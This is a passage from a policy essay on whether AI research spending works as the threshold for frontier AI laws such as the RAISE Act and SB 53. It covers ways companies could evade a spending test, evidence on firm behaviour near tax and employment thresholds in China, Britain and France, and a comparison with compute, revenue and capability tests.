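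A law could add a purpose-based rule for corporate structures that its definition of an affiliate misses. The New York State Senate's first version of the RAISE Act would have required courts to "disregard corporate formalities" if affiliated companies had arranged their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and this would frustrate the recovery of penalties or damages. The legislature dropped the clause before passing the bill. The clause dealt with who pays after a violation, not which companies are in scope, so a spending test would need to adapt it, perhaps by ignoring any step taken mainly to keep spending below the threshold.

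A purpose-based rule creates uncertainty for developers. Companies set up subsidiaries for tax reasons, to hire abroad and to limit their losses, and a developer with an innocent reason might still have to prove it. The word "unreasonably" gives developers some protection, and a procedure for asking the regulator in advance would also help.

#### Partners without common ownership

Companies can divide a project between them even if neither owns any part of the other. The RAISE Act, as passed by the New York State Senate, defined a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which would cover two companies that agreed to build a frontier model together. Casper and colleagues similarly treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer. Under either approach, the law should combine only the partners' spending on the joint project. Otherwise, a university that helped a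 developer with one experiment could have the developer's entire budget added to its own.

Companies could cooperate without an agreement by releasing models openly. One company could train a £60 million base model and publish it, and a friendly company could download it and spend another £60 million on it. Casper and colleagues' proposal would stop the first company from treating its own recent release as free, and would combine the two companies' spending if they had a contract. Without a contract, each company would be counted as having a £60 million model. A rule on "acting in concert" might still cover them, but a regulator would have to find emails showing that they had planned it.

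A stricter rule could count the full cost of any recent open model a developer builds on, whoever released it. That would cover the two friendly companies, but it would also cover every university group and startup that builds on open models. This is a large burden to impose to close a loophole that is already fairly unattractive, because the first company has to give its work to all its competitors. If that company wants to reuse the model without counting the cost, it also has to wait out the six months in Casper and colleagues' example, and base models become outdated quickly.

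### Cheap computing from a parent or investor

A parent company can lower a developer's costs by charging it less for computing. A training project that takes 50 million chip-hours costs £110 million at a market price of £2.20 an hour, but £60 million if the parent charges £1.20. The parent could also provide the chips for free, or an investor could use computing credits to pay for its shares in the developer.

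A market-price rule like the RAISE Act's applies regardless of these arrangements. *RTFB*, a commentary on the bill, describes the Act's definition of compute cost as "as clear and generous as one could hope". The definition is generous partly because the developer makes the assessment itself. The Act also used the phrase "cost incurred to pay for compute", so a developer that received its chips for free could argue that it had incurred no cost to value. Changing the phrase to "the market value of compute used" would avoid that argument.

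The market-price rule is harsh on a company that has negotiated a real discount. An independent startup that commits to three years of rental at £1.80 an hour pays £90 million for the same project, but the law counts £110 million, so the startup is in scope because of £20 million it never spent. A drafter could accept the contract price when the supplier is unrelated, but then every investor would have a reason to appear unrelated. Using the market price for everyone seems better, and the threshold can be set slightly higher to compensate.

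A parent company can lend a developer staff as well as chips. A hundred researchers at £300,000 a year each cost £30 million a year, and they may stay on the parent's payroll while they work for the developer. If the law counts staff costs, it should count lent staff at what they cost the lender.

### Distilling or buying someone else's model

Besides distillation, Pistillo and Villalobos discuss two ways to reuse a model. Kickstarting is similar to distillation, but the student may end up better than its teacher. Reincarnation uses a system already trained by reinforcement learning to train a new one faster. They also discuss model expansion, in which developers enlarge an existing model instead of starting again.

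They propose adjusting for the saving, so that a regulator counts what the model would have taken to train from scratch. If reuse saves a share *s* of the cost, the adjusted cost is

adjusted cost = actual cost ÷ (1 − *s*)

Choosing *s* is difficult. In one set of experiments, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute than ordinary models of the same quality, so a student model that cost £30 million would count as £75 million. Pistillo and Villalobos would allow for savings of up to about tenfold, which would make it £300 million. For model expansion they suggest 20% to 76%, so the same £30 million would count as anywhere from £37.5 million to £125 million. They admit that the experiments behind these estimates weren't designed to measure savings. A developer shouldn't acquire legal duties because a regulator picked one end of such a range.

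The RAISE Act avoided the calculation by giving distilled models a lower threshold of $5 million, but its definition of distillation left gaps. It covered "any supervised learning technique" that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. It did not cover a student model as large as its teacher, and it may not have covered one that learns by reinforcement learning, with the teacher grading its attempts. Nor did it clearly cover a student much better than its teacher. Changing the definition to "any training that substantially relies on another model or its outputs" would close these gaps, but it would also catch much routine work, since many companies use a strong model to write or check training examples. The lower threshold would then need to be well above $5 million.

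A simpler way to keep spending out of the count is to buy a finished model. If a developer goes bankrupt after spending £150 million on a model, a buyer might get it for £10 million, and a test based on the buyer's own spending would count only the £10 million. Under the RAISE Act, a buyer who received full intellectual property rights became the large developer, as long as the seller kept none. A seller that kept one minor right, such as the right to use the model in its own office, would apparently have prevented the buyer from becoming the large developer.

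A spending test could instead count a model's original cost as the buyer's own spending whenever the buyer gets the right to train the model further and supply it to others. A bank that licenses a private copy for its staff would have no right to supply it to others, so the cost wouldn't count toward the bank's total. The rule would lower the price a failed developer's creditors could get for its model, because some buyers wouldn't want the duties that came with it.

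### Low forecasts and spending spread over years

A threshold based on expected cost gives developers a reason to estimate low. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act both relied on what the developer had "reasonably assessed", and a developer that wants to stay under the threshold can usually find reasonable assumptions that put its estimate there.

A developer's contracts are harder to adjust than its forecasts. If it forecasts £95 million but has reserved 60 million chip-hours at £2 each for the run, it is preparing to spend £120 million. A law could presume that a run will cost at least as much as the capacity reserved for it. But honest developers also reserve extra hours in case of failures, and they would have to show what else they planned to do with them.

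A regulator could base duties on a developer's plans, as the first version of the RAISE Act did. That version applied to anyone who "sets out to train" a model that would make them a large developer "if completed as planned", and required a safety plan before training started. The passed version had no such clause. To discourage repeated low forecasts, a regulator could raise each forecast by the percentage the developer overspent last time. A developer that overspent by 25% on one model and forecasts £90 million for the next would then count as expecting to spend £112.5 million. This is harsh on a company that overspent once through bad luck, so the correction should lapse after an accurate forecast.

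Under a yearly test, a developer could lower one year's total by delaying payment. Suppose it uses £120 million of computing in 2027 but pays £50 million of that in January 2028. If the law counts only payments, the 2027 total is £70 million. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", so delaying the bill doesn't lower the total. A statute should also say that each amount counts once, on the date it is incurred or paid, whichever is earlier. Otherwise, the same £50 million could count in both years.

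The Act also has the most useful look-back period. On the first day of every month, it totals spending over the previous 36 months, so moving a bill from December to January doesn't help a developer stay under the limit. With a one-year window, a developer could spread a £180 million project evenly over two years and never exceed £90 million in the window. A second limit of £150 million over 24 months would catch this. It would also catch a laboratory that stays below the yearly threshold by spending a steady £80 million a year, because its two-year total is £160 million. Few developers would delay a model by a year just to avoid paperwork, so the second limit is worth having only if the duties are heavy.

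### Costs claimed as safety work

Developers could easily stretch an exemption for safety work, such as the one Casper and colleagues propose. Suppose a developer's counted costs are £115 million, including £20 million for post-training. The developer could say it spent £16 million of the £20 million teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests and follow instructions faithfully, and report £99 million.

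Casper and colleagues cite research on "safetywashing", the practice of presenting work that improves a model's abilities as safety work. Under their exemption, training a model to refuse criminal requests qualifies, while training it to follow instructions probably doesn't, because that also makes the model more capable. A developer unsure whether its work qualifies would have to either write a long justification or give up the exemption.

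The FRONTIER Act has no such exemption, so developers have nothing to claim, but a developer just below the threshold could come into scope by buying more tests. Another option is to cap the exemption at, say, 10% of total spending. The £115 million developer could then exempt at most £11.5 million, which would leave it over the threshold at £103.5 million, and no developer spending more than about £111 million could use the exemption to get below the threshold. The cap is unfair to a developer that really spends £30 million of its £120 million on safety, because £108 million of its spending would count instead of £90 million. For a threshold in the hundreds of millions, counting everything is simpler and does little harm, because testing is a small part of the cost.

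### Reports, audits, cloud records and witnesses

None of these rules works if the developer gives the regulator only one number. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all rely on compute figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to check those figures or whether developers have disclosed every relevant training run.

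Lawmakers could start by requiring yearly reports. The first version of the RAISE Act required large developers to send the attorney general an updated total of their compute cost each year, along with an outside auditor's report. A spending test could require developers to itemise the total.

But only large developers had to file, so a company that kept itself below the threshold would never have sent in the figures that might expose it. A British law could require a short report from any developer that spends more than £50 million, whether or not it has other duties. That would mean paperwork for some firms that will never reach £100 million.

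The same version of the bill also set penalties as a share of the compute cost the developer reported, up to 5% for a first violation. A developer with a true cost of $200 million would have faced a maximum penalty of $10 million, but could have cut it to $5.5 million by reporting $110 million. The passed version replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, which removed this reason to report less.

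The FRONTIER Act has detailed audit terms that a British law could borrow. The auditor gets access to all the records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But the auditor checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework, not whether it has counted its spending correctly. A spending test would need to add the second check, which calls for someone who understands both accounts and training runs. According to an analysis of SB 53 by the California Legislature, late amendments to the bill removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

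Cloud providers could supply figures that the developer doesn't control. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023 and revoked in January 2025, included a plan for American providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes such reporting as feasible, but notes that nobody has tested how accurate it is when customers try to evade it.

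Cloud records would be most useful against hidden or divided spending. If a developer rents £40 million of chips from each of three providers, a regulator with all three records can see that the total is £120 million. The records would not help much against relabelling, because a provider knows how many chips a customer used but often not why. A company that owns its data centres also has no outside provider to keep independent records. Honest customers would lose some privacy, since the size of a chip order can reveal a company's plans.

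Employees do know what the chips were used for. The SB 53 provisions described in the California analysis protect staff who report that a developer's activities pose a critical risk, or that it has made false statements about how it manages such risks. They would not cover a finance manager who reports that £30 million of spending on experiments was recorded in the wrong account. The first version of the RAISE Act had the same limit, and it covered contractors only if they worked on the risk of critical harm, which would usually exclude an outside bookkeeper.

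A law that uses a spending test should therefore protect anyone who tells the regulator about a false statement of spending or computing. This protection would probably cost honest firms less than the other tools. They would have to tell staff about it and accept that some reports will be mistaken.

### Whether evasion would be obvious

Ball and Ramakrishnan take the risk of evasion seriously but think it is manageable. They argue that few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so bad-faith attempts at evasion would probably be "particularly obvious".

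This is convincing for companies that split themselves up. New subsidiaries appear in public registers, researchers change employers, and someone has to sign for chip deliveries. A regulator that watches ten companies would notice if one of them became three with the same staff and office. The FRONTIER Act would make such splits even easier to notice by requiring large developers that aren't publicly traded to name everyone who owns at least 5% of them.

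Relabelling inside one company leaves no such traces. An outsider would see the same staff, chips and product whether the accounts recorded £165 million or £90 million for the model. Even Anthropic's prospectus wouldn't establish how much of its shared computing went to research. Having few companies to watch may actually make relabelling harder to detect. A tax inspector can compare a restaurant's takings with those of a thousand others, but an AI regulator would have perhaps a handful of similar developers, each with its own way of keeping accounts.

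The argument also depends on where the threshold is. The companies near a $1 billion threshold are large and well known, but those near a £100 million threshold form a larger group that includes firms the size of MiniMax, makers of coding tools and a few banks. The most famous developers are the easiest to watch, but they have the least to gain from hiding spending, because they would have to hide nearly all their research to get below either figure. Companies that spend slightly more than the threshold have the strongest incentive to hide some of it, and a regulator is likely to know much less about them.

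Obvious avoidance can also be legal. If the law doesn't count spending on failed runs, a developer can openly leave out £25 million of it, and the regulator can't stop it from doing so.

In a small field, the regulator can look for signs of relabelling by comparing what developers report. If most models of a certain ability cost around £300 million and a developer reports spending £90 million on a similar one, the regulator has a reason to ask for the full accounts. The figure might still be true, since some capable models, such as DeepSeek's V3, probably cost less than £100 million even with all spending counted.

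## What tax reliefs and other thresholds show about how firms respond

No American frontier AI law now uses a model's cost to decide who is covered, so most of what economists know about how firms behave near such a threshold comes from tax and labour law. Chinese and British companies have had a financial reason to overstate their research, while French companies have had a reason to understate how many people they employ. An AI developer just above a spending threshold is in a position closer to that of the French companies.

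### China's tax cut for research-heavy firms

China charges high-tech companies a lower income tax rate if their research spending reaches a set share of their sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied this scheme using the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. The standard rate was 25%, and qualifying firms paid 15%. To qualify, small firms had to spend 6% of sales on research, medium-sized firms 4%, and firms with sales above 200 million yuan (about $30 million) 3%.

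Economists call this kind of threshold a notch, because crossing it changes the tax on all of a firm's profit. For example, a firm with sales of 1 billion yuan and a taxable profit of 100 million would pay the full rate if it reported 29 million yuan of research, but would save about 10 million yuan in tax if it reported 30 million.

A chart of how many firms spend each share of their sales on research has spikes at 3%, 4% and 6%, a pattern known as bunching. If firms had ignored the scheme, the chart would be fairly smooth. Each size group bunched only at its own threshold. Large foreign-owned firms already paid low tax rates before 2008 and did not bunch then, but they began to bunch at 3% once a reform took those rates away. This is strong evidence that the tax cut caused the spikes.

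To measure the effect, Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to the parts of the chart away from each threshold and used it to estimate what the rest would have looked like without the scheme. They estimated that the scheme raised reported research in 2011 by about 25% among large firms in the affected range, 17% among medium-sized ones and 10% among small ones. About half of the large firms that could have moved up to the threshold and about 80% of the small ones did not, probably partly because the scheme also required an audit and a minimum share of graduates on the staff.

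A firm can report more research by doing more of it or by relabelling other costs. Chinese accounting rules list research under administrative expenses, alongside office salaries, business travel and equipment. Chen and colleagues therefore checked whether other administrative expenses fell at the point where reported research reached the threshold. Among large firms, they fell by 0.8% of sales. For a firm with sales of 1 billion yuan, that is 8 million of the 30 million yuan of research it needs to reach the threshold. The falls were larger in the other two size groups, at 1.3% and 1.4% of sales. These expenses did not fall at a threshold that applied to a different size group.

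Using a model of firms' choices fitted to the data for large companies, Chen and colleagues estimate that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research on average. The share varied a lot, from 4.3% for a firm at the tenth percentile to 42.3% at the ninetieth. Much of the response was real, though, and the median firm that joined the scheme increased its actual research by 16.4%. (A working-paper version, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), gives a figure of 30%, but that is relabelling as a share of the *increase* in reported research.)

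The fall in administrative expenses might overstate the relabelling. A company that had not separated out its research costs before might identify genuine ones once it had a financial reason to. Chen and colleagues reran the model assuming that such reclassification of genuine costs explained a quarter of the fall, and their other estimates barely changed.

Firms could also have qualified by understating their sales, which would have raised research as a share of sales, but there was no sign that they did. The tax authority held invoices from the firms' trading partners, and managers may not have wanted to report low sales because their bosses judged them on sales. Firms instead manipulated how their costs were categorized, which they decided themselves.

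### False claims for British tax relief

British research tax relief gives companies a similar reason to exaggerate their research spending. Most of the relief has no notch, but since 2023 loss-making smaller firms have been able to get extra support if research makes up a large enough share of their total spending, originally 40%. HMRC had estimated error and fraud at 3.6% of the relief for 2020–21, but raised the estimate to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion, after its compliance officers fully audited a random sample of 500 claims from small and medium-sized businesses (HMRC 2023).

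The first two rows of the table come from HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024), and the rest come from the accounts HMRC published in 2026. The last two rows are projections from earlier audits.

| Year | Error and fraud, £ million | Share of all relief | Share in the schemes for smaller firms | Share of large businesses' claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 1,127 | 16.7% | 24.4% | – |
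| 2021–22 | 1,337 | 17.6% | 25.8% | – |
| 2022–23 | 759 | 9.9% | 14.7% | 0.8% |
| 2023–24 | 493 | 6.4% | 11.1% | 1.3% |
| 2024–25 | 442 | 5.3% | 11.0% | 1.3% |
| 2025–26 | 475 | 5.3% | 11.0% | 1.3% |

These estimates are uncertain, and HMRC thinks the true overall rate for 2023–24 could be anywhere from 3.8% to 11.1%. The figure for smaller firms that year comes from a sample of 350 claims. Officers had finished checking 334 of them and found that 109, about a third, included spending that didn't qualify. HMRC then added an allowance for errors its officers might have missed. For large businesses, it had previously used assumptions drawn from corporation tax as a whole, but for 2023–24 its specialists reviewed 106 actual claims on paper. The better method probably explains why the rate for large businesses went up while the others went down.

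In the 2021–22 sample, 30% of claims included no qualifying research, and another 21% claimed too much for research that did take place. In an example HMRC gives, an agent persuades a small restaurant to claim for developing recipes. The restaurant receives £4,000, pays the agent £1,600 of it, and a year later has to return the full £4,000 with interest. In accommodation and catering, an estimated 91% of the money claimed was for work that didn't qualify.

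HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of the cases it examined. It counts a case as fraud only if an officer finds evidence that the company deliberately misrepresented itself, so there may have been more. Even if there wasn't, many companies seem to have misunderstood the definition of research or made little effort to understand it.

HMRC and the government then made it harder to submit false claims. From August 2023, companies had to claim online, describe their projects, and name a responsible company officer and any agent who had helped. Before that, about half of claimants had sent no supporting information. HMRC also increased the number of staff working on these claims from around 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500, and the share of claims they checked rose from 10% to 17% in a year.

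The number of claims fell from 83,240 for 2021–22 to 65,690 for 2022–23. The largest falls in value were in claims for less than £20,000 of spending, and in sectors such as hospitality where HMRC expects little research. This is roughly what we would expect if the checks were deterring people from making false claims.

Some genuine claimants may have given up too. The Chartered Institute of Taxation, a professional body, made this complaint in *R&D tax relief crackdown deterring genuine claims, Institute warns*. TaxWatch's *Are small businesses tax dodgers or tax victims?* reports several recent cases in which tribunals found that HMRC had refused legitimate claims. In another case, a small business kept more than £335,000 it was not entitled to, because HMRC had missed a two-year deadline for querying its return.

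### French firms with 49 employees on paper

French companies take on extra duties when they reach 50 employees, including setting up a works council (an elected body that represents staff) and sharing some profits with employees. Far more companies report 49 employees than 50 in their tax returns. Economists had mostly taken this to mean that firms stop hiring to avoid the duties, and one influential estimate of the cost to the economy was 3.4% of GDP.

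Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, recalculated each company's headcount from the social security records, which list the dates and hours of every job, using the same definition as the tax return. The spike at 49 employees disappeared, and many of the companies that had reported 49 turned out to have 50 or more.

The tax returns were not very accurate for companies of any size. Only 10% to 20% of companies reported the headcount that the records implied, and even well below the threshold about half reported too few employees. But at 50 employees, the share reporting too few rose to about 70%. Understating by exactly one employee became much more common at 50 employees, understating by two became more common at 51, and so on. Careless bookkeeping would not so often produce a reported headcount of exactly 49. Askenazy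 and colleagues still found this pattern among companies more than 20 employees over the threshold.

The false figure worked even though the law used a different one. Companies had to set up a works council once they had employed at least 50 full-time-equivalent workers for 12 months out of the previous three years. Employees and unions couldn't work out that number because they didn't have the details of every contract, but they could often find the headcount from the company's accounts online. The share of companies with a works council jumped from about 25% to 60% when the reported headcount reached 50, but hardly changed when the full-time-equivalent number reached 50.

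Companies also risked very little by getting the headcount on their tax return wrong. The figure generally had no effect on the tax they owed, so there was no fine for errors, and tax and labour inspectors paid it little attention. Social security records, by contrast, were produced automatically by payroll software, errors in them could lead to heavy fines, and employees' pensions depended on them.

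There is little evidence that the threshold actually made companies smaller. *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees* (2022), a shorter account of the research, compares companies that had 50 to 55 employees but reported fewer than 50 with companies of the same size that reported at least 50. The gap in size between the two groups did not widen in later years. Some companies may still have turned down work to stay small, but if many had, the recalculated headcounts should show a spike as well.

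### Why bunching is hard to see in AI

It would be hard to use the same methods to show whether AI developers keep their models just below a threshold, because there are so few developers. The French study could draw on thousands of companies. Suppose ten developers each have one model, and the models' costs are spread at random between £50 million and £150 million. On average, one of the ten would fall between £90 million and £100 million. Finding three or more in that range would look suspicious, but it would happen by chance about 7% of the time.

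Outsiders also rarely know a model's cost or compute well enough to say which side of a threshold it is on. Epoch AI's inputs for GPT-4.5 are consistent with a cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion. A developer that publishes no figure might be hiding how close it came to 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, or might just not want competitors to know how it trains its models, so the missing figure isn't good evidence for either explanation.

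AI developers may be more likely than French employers to make a real change, because a small one costs them so little. A developer planning a £110 million training run could cut it by a tenth and spend £99 million. Under the scaling law behind Pistillo and Villalobos's 15% rule for fine-tuning, the smaller run would increase the model's average error by

0.9^(−0.15) − 1 ≈ 1.6%

which is below the 2% they treat as a real difference. A French company with 55 employees would have to lose six of them to get to 49.

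This would be legal, and an auditor would find nothing false. It would also leave the public with a model about as capable as the one the law was meant to cover. This is much less attractive to a developer well above the threshold. Cutting a £200 million run to £99 million would increase the error by about 11%, and few companies competing at the frontier would accept that to avoid writing a safety plan.

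### How much carries over to a spending threshold

Chinese and British companies moved costs into the research category in their accounts. A developer near a regulatory threshold would want to move costs out of it, and there's no obvious reason why that should be harder, since both depend on a company's freedom to choose how it classifies its own costs.

The size of the effect is much less certain. If AI developers hid 24.2% of their true research spending, the average relabelled share in China, any developer spending less than about £132 million could report under £100 million. At the ninetieth-percentile share of 42.3%, that figure would rise to about £173 million. But the Chinese firms relabelled spending to get a large tax cut, and a safety duty might cost a developer much less than that tax cut was worth. Firms seem to relabel more when they have more to gain. When Chen and colleagues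 simulated a more generous version of the scheme, with a 6% threshold and a preferential rate of 10% instead of 21%, the relabelled share rose by almost ten percentage points. A law that only required developers to publish a report should therefore lead to less relabelling than one that could delay a release.

HMRC's low error rate for large businesses, 1.3%, is mildly encouraging, because any company near a £100 million threshold would be large. But HMRC supervises these businesses unusually closely. It assigns a compliance manager to each of about 2,000 businesses and reviews every research claim they make. A new AI regulator could not assume it would get a similar rate without similar staff. The rate also depends on whether reviewers can recognise a bad claim, which is easier when a restaurant claims for its recipes than when an AI company claims for a training experiment.

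The jump from 3.6% to 16.7% shows that early estimates of evasion can be much too low. HMRC learned how many claims were wrong only when it audited some at random, including ones it had no reason to suspect. An AI regulator that investigated only the developers it already suspected could also underestimate evasion. Perhaps only a few dozen companies would spend more than £50 million, so the regulator could audit all of them every few years instead of taking a sample. Chen and colleagues similarly think that concentrating checks on a small number of firms makes relabelling more costly for those firms.

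The French case is the closest match, because the companies were avoiding duties, and it is also the most discouraging. The headcount set out in law was hard to calculate, companies supplied the figure that people used in practice, and nobody penalised a wrong one. Yearly AI research spending would be at least as hard to calculate. If the law let developers report it without an audit or a fine for false figures, I would expect a similar result, with suspiciously many developers reporting about £95 million, just below the threshold.

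Developers have one reason to report high figures that French employers lacked. A company raising money may want investors to see how much it spends on research, much as Chinese managers wanted to show good sales. A regulator could ask for the budget a developer showed its investors and compare it with the official return.

### Comparing tax claims with a regulator's figures

A regulator could also compare a developer's reported spending with its tax relief claims. Suppose a developer tells an AI regulator that it spent £90 million on frontier research, but claims tax relief on £130 million of research for the same year. At least one of the figures may be wrong, and the developer has to explain the £40 million difference.

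The difference could be innocent, for example if the company spent £40 million on robotics or a new kind of battery, which qualifies for relief but has nothing to do with frontier AI. The project descriptions that HMRC now collects would help a regulator check this. A tax claim lower than the figure reported to the regulator would usually be no cause for concern, since a sensible AI law would count routine training runs that tax relief leaves out. A project should prompt questions if it appears in the tax claim as research on a general-purpose model but is missing from the report to the regulator.

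A careful developer could avoid the conflict by leaving the £40 million out of both, but it would then lose the tax relief on that spending. If relief is worth 15p for each pound of research, it would lose £6 million a year. The comparison therefore makes it costly to stay below the threshold even when it doesn't expose anyone, and a developer would hide the spending only if it expected the duties to cost more than the lost relief. A developer that needed to hide only £5 million would lose £750,000.

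The check would miss a developer that doesn't claim British tax relief, which could include an American company that does its research and pays its taxes at home. It would also come late, because HMRC received the claims in its latest complete sample at least seven months after the accounting period ended, and some more than a year after. A regulator could use the claims to penalise a false report, but not to make a developer take precautions before training.

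Someone would also have to compare the records. The French government held both the tax returns and the social security records for years. Its statisticians noticed that the headcounts in the tax returns were poor, and from 2008 they replaced most of them with better ones for their own purposes. Inspectors, however, went on enforcing the law without using either set of headcounts. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that the authorities systematically use reliable records to monitor company size. In Britain, an AI law would need to let HMRC share details of claims for research tax relief, which are otherwise confidential, and assign a body to follow up any mismatch.

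A developer whose tax claim and regulatory report disagree should have the chance to reconcile the two figures before it faces a penalty. Mismatched records can have innocent explanations, as HMRC found when it used Home Office travel records to look for people who were still receiving Child Benefit after leaving the country. A pilot went well, and HMRC estimated that the method would save £366 million over about five years. But when HMRC expanded it in August 2025, the checks caught many families who were entitled to the money, and HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October. It restarted in March 2026 after making several changes. Tax claims and regulatory reports would disagree for innocent reasons at least as often, because they rest on different definitions.

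## Whether compute, revenue or capability tests draw the line better

A legislator who worries that developers will understate their spending could instead base the threshold on training compute, revenue or a model's abilities. The table rates these tests on the five criteria for a good threshold. It also covers pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in November 2026 as a basis for limits on development.

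| Test | Tracks risk | Known early | Outsiders can check it | Hard to manipulate | Spares ordinary business |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research spending | Loosely | Yes | With full accounts | Not near the line | If the definition is narrow |
| Training compute | Fairly well, but less than before | Yes | With chip records | Partly | Yes |
| Revenue | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Mostly | No |
| Capability | Best | No | With independent testing | Partly | Mostly |
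| Pretraining loss | Misses later training | After pretraining | With a shared test text | No | Yes |

### Compute

California's SB 53 uses a compute threshold and a revenue threshold. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 FLOP, or has started training one and intends to use that much. A "large frontier developer" must also have had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), every frontier developer must publish a short report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Only the large ones must publish and follow a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

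The EU's line is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP, but passing it only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (Maldonado) explains that a developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the line. Caputo (2025) expects the number to matter more in practice than the word "presumption" suggests, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. The Commission's AI Office can't test every general-purpose model, and the FLOP count is the only firm cutoff it has for deciding which ones to examine.

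Compute avoids most of the accounting problems of a spending test. A training run takes the same number of operations whether the developer rents its chips, owns them or gets them free from an investor, and exchange rates don't matter. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that developers can estimate the number before training and regulators can verify it afterwards. A bank that spends £140 million on AI subscriptions but trains no models is far below a compute threshold. There would still be disputes over whether to count the operations used in failed runs and teacher models.

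The number of models that pass 10^26 FLOP is uncertain. Maldonado cites an Epoch AI projection of roughly 30 notable models above that line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, and objects that the line was meant to cover only a handful. In May 2026, however, Sexton's *What Are Frontier AI Models?* reported that only a handful were believed to have passed it.

Anthropic's disclosures on 4 December 2026 suggest one reason for the low count. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes post-training. A commenter there notes that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

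Under SB 53, a Claude model below 10^26 FLOP is not a frontier model, so Anthropic can release one without publishing the report the law requires for frontier models. A developer that never passed that threshold would have no duties under the law. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, thinks such a developer could stay at the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

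Kaplan thinks computing may still be the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning need so much of it. This is a good argument for a test based on each developer's spending. Anthropic spent at least $5.9 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. A yearly spending test would easily cover the company, even if all its models fell below California's compute threshold.

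Another option is to lower the compute threshold. Anthropic has proposed 10^25 FLOP for large developers since June. McCandlish accepts that this might affect Anthropic more than most, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the compute used to train the leading models and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026)). McCandlish and Sacks could both be right about the numbers if other developers' largest training runs use far more compute than Anthropic's.

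#### Reasoning and distillation

A model can often solve harder problems if it uses more computing to answer, so letting it work on a question for an hour instead of a minute can make it more capable without changing its training compute. Caputo doubts that the EU's phrase "cumulative compute used for training" can cover this extra computing without stretching its meaning a lot. Counting the computing used for answers as well would mostly measure the size of the developer's customer base.

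Distillation also weakens the measure, since the student model gets much of its ability from computing somebody else paid for. In *What I learned this week*, Dwarkesh estimates that if a trillion tokens from a strong model were enough to copy most of what it can do, they would cost $25 million at $25 per million tokens. Dwarkesh admits that the trillion is a guess. Developers can also shrink a model they already have, with hardly any new training, by storing its parameters less precisely or removing some of them.

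This kind of copying seems to help Chinese developers keep up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind American developers, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. Distillation is only one way they do this; they also reuse published ideas and buy similar training data.

### Revenue

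Revenue is the easiest of these quantities to audit. An inspector can compare the developer's invoices with its bank receipts and its customers' records, and companies already prepare the figure for shareholders and tax authorities. Research spending is harder to audit because someone has to decide the purpose of each computing job.

Revenue can still be counted in more than one way. Suppose customers pay $520 million for a developer's models, half of it through cloud companies that keep 20% of what they collect. The developer's revenue is $520 million if it counts as the seller in every sale, but $468 million if the cloud companies count as the sellers in their half and the developer records only what they pass on. But auditors handle such questions in many industries, and a developer can't change the answer by renaming a project.

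Revenue is a weak test because it has little to do with danger. A laboratory with £400 million from investors and nothing to sell has no revenue, however capable its models are. MiniMax and Z.ai both had revenue far below $500 million in 2025, although each spent more than £100 million a year on research computing. A developer that gives its models away can stay below a revenue threshold indefinitely if someone else funds it.

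A revenue test also treats income from groceries or mortgages like income from AI. A supermarket chain that trains one model just above 10^26 FLOP is a large frontier developer under SB 53, while a startup that trains the same model may not be. That makes some sense if the purpose is to spare companies that can't afford the paperwork, and the Act describes the category as meant for "well-resourced" developers. Counting only AI income, as Anthropic's framework does, would better reflect a company's AI business, but someone would have to decide how much of a search engine's advertising income comes from AI.

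Revenue works only as a second condition, because a revenue test alone would cover every large company in the country. The level of the revenue threshold also matters. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million, and legislators raised it to $500 million to address opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Brookings estimates that five to eight companies now fall under the law.

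### Capability

A capability test measures what a model can do, so it can cover a cheap distilled model as easily as an expensive one. The EU's AI Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to those of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as those models improve, and nobody has to amend a number.

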